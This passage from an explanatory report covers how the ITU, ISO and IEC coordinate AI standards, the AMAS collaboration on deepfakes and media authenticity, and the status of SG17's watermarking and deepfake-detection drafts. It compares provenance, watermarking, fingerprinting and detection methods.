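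The ITU's January report and July programme also don't mention a third summit. The organisers announced the Seoul summit more than a year in advance, so another seems unlikely soon.

### Can a catalogue or a statement prevent duplicate standards?

At the database's launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the panel that the number of standards often confuses governments and companies, and that some standards may overlap or be unfit for purpose. The UK government's representative, Paul Gaskell, said Britain wanted standards bodies to coordinate globally to avoid duplication and fragmentation.

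TechUK argued after the Seoul summit that convergence on common standards would lower the cost of compliance for businesses that operate across borders. If two security standards require the same tests in different forms, a company may have to pay for both. If the requirements conflict, it may have to build two versions of its product.

The database can help committees avoid unknowingly duplicating each other's standards. An editor who searches it before proposing a work item may find that another body has already done the work, and may decide to refer to that text or work with its editors. However, neither the database nor the Seoul Statement gives anyone the power to stop a committee from writing a duplicate.

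But committees often know about each other's work and continue anyway, as SG17 and ETSI did with their security requirements for AI systems. The two organisations have different members, and each has its own reasons for wanting a standard. A catalogue would have given them little new information.

Some duplication is also reasonable when it is too early to settle on one design, as it may be for the identity of AI agents, because competing standards are one way to find out which design works. Duplication becomes a problem later if several incompatible standards survive and users have to support them all.

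Other forms of cooperation go further than listing standards. Joint standards such as JPEG AI produce one specification where there might have been two. Borrowing from another body's text, as SG17 did for X.2211, should at least keep the terms consistent. Both approaches require experts to agree on technical content, which takes far more effort than filling in a form.

Standards bodies can also talk to each other before they draft standards. ITU-T's joint coordination activity on AI seeks cooperation with standards bodies, industry consortia and academics, according to the ITU's *Terms of Reference for the Joint Coordination Activity on Artificial Intelligence (JCA-AI)*. The ITU, ISO and IEC also have a Standardization Programme Coordination Group, which Digital Watch lists among their existing channels for cooperation. Participants can use these groups to discuss overlaps, which a database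 does not allow, but the groups still depend on persuasion.

Gill wanted something similar for AI standards in general. He said standards bodies should meet regularly to discuss their standards and how people use them, take in feedback and reduce overlap. Two summits fourteen months apart do not meet that request. Gill also said the usual process for developing a standard was "not fit for purpose" for AI because it could not respond quickly enough.

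The standards bodies' leaders accepted much of this. The ITU's Onoe agreed that standards had to keep pace with AI, and pointed to the ITU's partnership with ISO and IEC as the way to cover the field. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, called for more structured collaboration. In ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*, he described a "real need" to translate principles into governance. Neither explained who would decide when two committees want to write the same standard.

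Closer coordination between the large organisations could leave smaller ones with even less influence. Tech.eu pointed out that large European companies are well represented in standards bodies but start-ups often are not, and remarked that "alignment on paper is easy". Sung Hwan Cho, ISO's president, told the launch panel that a third of the members of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI come from developing countries. That is better evidence about the representation of countries than of companies, and SG17's own figures show that membership is a poor guide to who writes the drafts.

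According to Gibson, the priorities that governments agreed in Doha include helping developing countries build AI skills. But the published summary does not address how the ITU should share its work on AI standards with ISO, IEC or anyone else.

The database would be modestly improved by a field where editors list the existing standards they have compared with their draft and explain why another is needed. The promised coordination committee would be the natural body to request this field, since its job includes deciding what metadata the entries should contain.

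## What does the ITU's collaboration on deepfakes do, and where does SG17 come in?

Deepfakes are images, audio or video made or altered with AI, often to show things that never happened. The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate standards on them through the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS). AMAS covers a much narrower field than the Exchange Database, and its members include companies and civil society groups as well as standards bodies.

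AMAS came out of a workshop at the AI for Good summit on 31 May 2024. According to the ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024), participants agreed that the ITU should convene the group under the World Standards Cooperation, its partnership with ISO and IEC. They asked the group to provide a forum for standards bodies, map existing standards, find gaps, and help governments match their rules to standards.

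The collaboration's members include the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that writes a specification for recording where media came from. Microsoft, the Chinese research academy CAICT, the technology companies DataTrails and Deep Media, and the human rights organisation WITNESS also take part.

Alessandra Sala of the image library Shutterstock chaired the ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* in mid-2025, according to the collaboration's web page. The work has three "pillars": technical, led by Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor in Lausanne; policy, led by Cindy Parokkil of ISO; and communications, led by Mike Mullane of IEC. Ebrahimi also heads JPEG, the committee behind the image format, and Rosenthol presented C2PA's specification at the founding workshop. Both men know the subject well, but their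 own organisations have standards to promote in the field they are mapping.

AMAS published two papers in July 2025, one technical and one on policy, but it does not issue standards. Both papers include a disclaimer that the standards bodies have not formally approved them.

### Five kinds of standard

The technical paper has 34 entries. Most are standards or drafts, and AMAS sorts nearly all of them into five clusters. The Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* reproduces the paper with a translation.

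Content provenance is a verifiable record of where a piece of media came from and how it was altered. The best-known standard is C2PA's Content Credentials. A camera or editing program records facts such as the device, the date and any edits, then signs this record together with a hash, a short code computed from the file. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the code no longer matches and the check fails. Each recorded edit adds another signed entry, forming a chain. The signatures use SG17's X.509 certificates.

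The trust and authenticity cluster covers ways to decide whether to believe a file. JPEG Trust, a joint ISO/IEC standard, puts "trust indicators" in an image, and users set a profile of the indicators that matter to them. A newspaper might require a signed record from the camera, while someone sharing holiday photos might not. The cluster also includes deepfake detection. Some detectors look for physical inconsistencies, such as odd reflections in the eyes, and others are neural networks trained on real and fake examples.

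An asset identifier is a code for a particular work, as an ISBN is for a book. Software computes an International Standard Content Code (ISO 24138) from the content itself, so anyone with a copy can recompute it.

Rights declarations specify what others may do with content. One example is robots.txt, an IETF standard for a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers, programs that collect web pages, sometimes to train AI, should not access. The file works only if a crawler's operator chooses to respect it.

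Watermarking adds a signal to pixels or sound that people do not notice but a detector can read. The Open Binding of Content Identifiers, from the film and television engineers' society SMPTE, uses a watermark to attach an identifier to audio.

The paper is useful as a list of standards, but it explains poorly what each one does. Eight entries, on subjects as different as copyright protection and watermark testing, end with the same sentence about making content easy to identify and retrieve. AMAS also labelled SG17's watermarking draft "Published, but temporary", although the link leads to a working document from a meeting. The ITU has promised to update the paper over time.

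### A photograph that loses its metadata

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera signs a record of the time and the device. A newspaper editor then crops and brightens the picture, and the editing program adds a signed entry listing both changes. Before publishing, the newspaper embeds a watermark in the picture and stores a copy of the record in a database. It also stores a fingerprint, a code computed from the pixels that still matches after moderate changes to the picture.

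A reader then downloads the picture and posts it on a platform that strips metadata from every upload, including the signed record. The missing record does not show whether the picture is genuine, because most genuine photographs never had one.

The watermark is still in the pixels. A fact-checker with the right detector can read it and follow it to the newspaper's stored record. The fact-checker can also compute a fingerprint from the posted copy and look for a match in the database, which works even if the newspaper never embedded a watermark. A content code would have been lost with the rest of the metadata, but software can recompute it.

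Any rights terms in the metadata, however, are gone, and the robots.txt file on the newspaper's website does not apply to the platform.

A deepfake detector can estimate whether the picture looks synthetic, but the fact-checker cannot use it to find out who took the picture or when.

A surviving watermark does not prove that the picture is unaltered either, because a watermark that withstands harmless edits may also withstand a deceptive one. The fact-checker still has to compare the posted copy with the original. The untouched photograph will pass every technical check even if somebody posts it with a caption placing the flood in another country.

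### How well do the techniques work?

The ITU concluded from the 2024 workshop that signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints are each too fragile to rely on alone. Content Credentials need support from devices and platforms everywhere, and people have to know that they exist. Detectors are often less accurate on fakes made by methods that were not in their training data. Ordinary changes such as compression and blurring can also reduce their accuracy, so a detector that does well in a laboratory may do badly on a video that has been forwarded several times.

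The ITU says in its account of the workshop that the best watermarks "can be impervious" to cropping, rotation and added noise. But in the summary of SG17's own draft, it warns that new editing tools and other forms of interference have made watermarks "increasingly difficult" to extract. Both can be true, but because the result depends on the watermark and the edit, a platform that has to choose a watermark needs measurements.

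The technical paper gives no performance figures, such as the share of watermarks that survive re-uploading or how often a detector flags a genuine photograph. According to the ITU, TikTok said at the AMAS workshop in July 2025 that automated technology accounted for more than 80 percent of the violent videos it removed in 2024. That figure is not about deepfakes, and it leaves out the videos that the technology missed.

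The choice of measure also matters. At the 2024 workshop, Li Wenyu of CAICT presented several measures for detectors. The simplest is accuracy, the share of all files that a detector classifies correctly. A platform might receive a million photographs, of which 1,000 are deepfakes. A detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine photographs would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine photographs. Its accuracy would be 99 percent, but about nine in ten of the photographs it flagged would be genuine.

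Such mistakes waste time, and a false warning would also give people an excuse to dismiss authentic material as deepfakes. Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS, pointed out at the 2024 workshop that people already do this.

The workshop's recommendation was to combine the techniques. Signed metadata holds the details, a watermark leads back to those details if a platform strips the metadata, and a fingerprint works without anything embedded in the file. This combination works well for the flood photograph, because its publisher wants people to be able to trace it. It helps much less with a deepfake whose maker never signs or marks anything. People then have to rely on detectors and fact-checkers, and the workshop's advice was to keep updating the detectors as the fakes improve.

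### What AMAS recommends to governments

The policy paper is by Buttle and Parokkil (2025), in *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards*. They wrote it mainly for policymakers and regulators, and propose that governments organise their rules around three tasks:

- prevention, through labels, watermarks, provenance tools, risk assessments and public education
- detection of manipulated content, with safeguards for personal data
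- response, through penalties, ways to dispute a decision, and blocking sites that often host infringing content

According to the ITU's summary, the paper also recommends that governments take part in writing standards, use international standards when they test new rules on a small scale, and consider certifying systems that authenticate media. It recommends that companies use digital signatures and secure timestamps, and appoint someone to follow the standards.

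The paper comes from the standards bodies' secretariats, so its recommendation of standards is unsurprising. Its most valuable proposal is certification, because independent testing could produce the measurements that the technical paper lacks. Blocking websites is much riskier because it can also remove lawful material. Buttle and Parokkil acknowledge that policymakers have to balance preventing harm against freedom of expression.

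AMAS set out to find gaps in the standards, but its technical paper describes them only in general terms and does not name a particular standard to write. The paper calls for harmonising overlapping standards, developing new ways to watermark synthetic media, and running more pilot projects.

Buttle and Parokkil describe more specific gaps in law and policy. Countries lack agreed penalties and ways to enforce them across borders. The EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, but does not explicitly classify deceptive deepfakes as high-risk. There is also no globally accepted framework for digital identity, so it is hard to verify who is behind a piece of content from another country.

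SG17 works on identity, and its focus group on trust and identity could help fill this gap. But Gregory argued at the 2024 workshop that how content was made and how it spreads may matter more than who made it. A person filming police violence may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a useful standard would let them show that the video is unaltered without giving their name.

In 2026, the ITU publicised the work of AMAS's young researchers. According to the ITU's programme page, *AMAS Young Researcher*, senior members of the collaboration mentor master's, doctoral and MBA students. One project concerns "Policy-as-Code", which usually means writing rules in a form that software can apply. The ITU scheduled an AMAS session on new research and tools at AI for Good on 9 July, the same day as SG17's workshop on AI agents.

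WITNESS and the Forum on Information and Democracy held a meeting in Geneva the day before, separately from AMAS. WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026) lists governments, humanitarian organisations, news media and standards bodies among the participants. The meeting included people who use authenticity tools as well as those who specify them.

### SG17's watermarking draft

SG17's main text on media authenticity is draft X.2210, which gives guidance on setting objectives for digital watermarking, choosing an algorithm and offering watermarking as a service. Deepfakes are a small part of what it covers. The work item page for the ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* lists typical uses that include tracing leaked data and protecting live video streams. Three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile, support the draft.

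SG17 registered the item on 11 March 2024, more than two months before the workshop that created AMAS, so AMAS did not prompt this work. Study Group 16, whose multimedia work is now in SG21, had also replied to SG17 about the draft before the workshop, in a letter the ITU received on 9 May (ITU, 2024).

SG17 determined the draft in December 2025. In the ITU's *TSB Circular 104* (2026), the Director asked any government that opposed considering the draft for approval in June to explain why and suggest changes. Work on the text continued during the June meeting, and the page for the ITU's *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) lists new versions from 4 and 5 June.

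SG17 did not approve it. The ITU's (2026) summary of the meeting gives no reason, and the late revisions are not enough to show that a government objected. The ITU gave official notice of the result in *TSB Circular 142* (2026).

The next step for X.2210 is also unclear. It is not among the 19 drafts in the ITU's following consultation on SG17 texts, which does include X.2211 on the security of AI systems, so approval at SG17's January 2027 meeting looks unlikely.

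### Testing deepfake detectors

At the same June meeting, SG17 opened work item X.sem-ddm, a "Security Evaluation Methodology" for deepfake detection models, under Question 16/17 on AI security. The meeting summary gives only the title, but the word "security" suggests that the standard will test detectors' resistance to deliberate attacks as well as their accuracy.

SG21 was already working on something similar. Its draft H.VADS sets out requirements, measures and methods for assessing services that detect fake video. Another draft, H.MMAUTH, lets a government or news organisation sign a video stream so that viewers can check it. Viewers get the key from a separate trusted source, because a key sent with the video could also be fake.

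The main texts divide up as follows:

| Organisation | Text | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | Content Credentials | Signed provenance records | Published |
| ISO | ISO 22144 | Content credentials as an ISO standard | In progress in July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC | JPEG Trust, Part 1 | Trust indicators, mainly for images | Published |
| SG21 | H.MMAUTH | Signing video | In progress in July 2025 |
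| SG21 | H.VADS | Assessing video detection services | In progress in July 2025 |
| SG17 | X.2210 | Using watermarks | Not approved in June 2026 |
| SG17 | X.sem-ddm | Evaluating deepfake detection models | Opened in June 2026 |

C2PA, ISO and IEC handle most of the work on provenance, and SG17 is not competing with them. The likely overlap is inside the ITU, between X.sem-ddm and H.VADS. A company that sells a video detection service built on its own model might have to pass both tests. The tests could complement each other if SG21 measured performance on ordinary video and SG17 measured resistance to attack, but the two titles don't make clear whether they will.

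AMAS may have had some influence on X.sem-ddm. Its founding workshop identified detection technology and performance benchmarks as areas where the ITU could write standards, and the new item fits that description. But the ITU's summary of the June meeting does not mention AMAS, and the subject already fell within Question 16/17.
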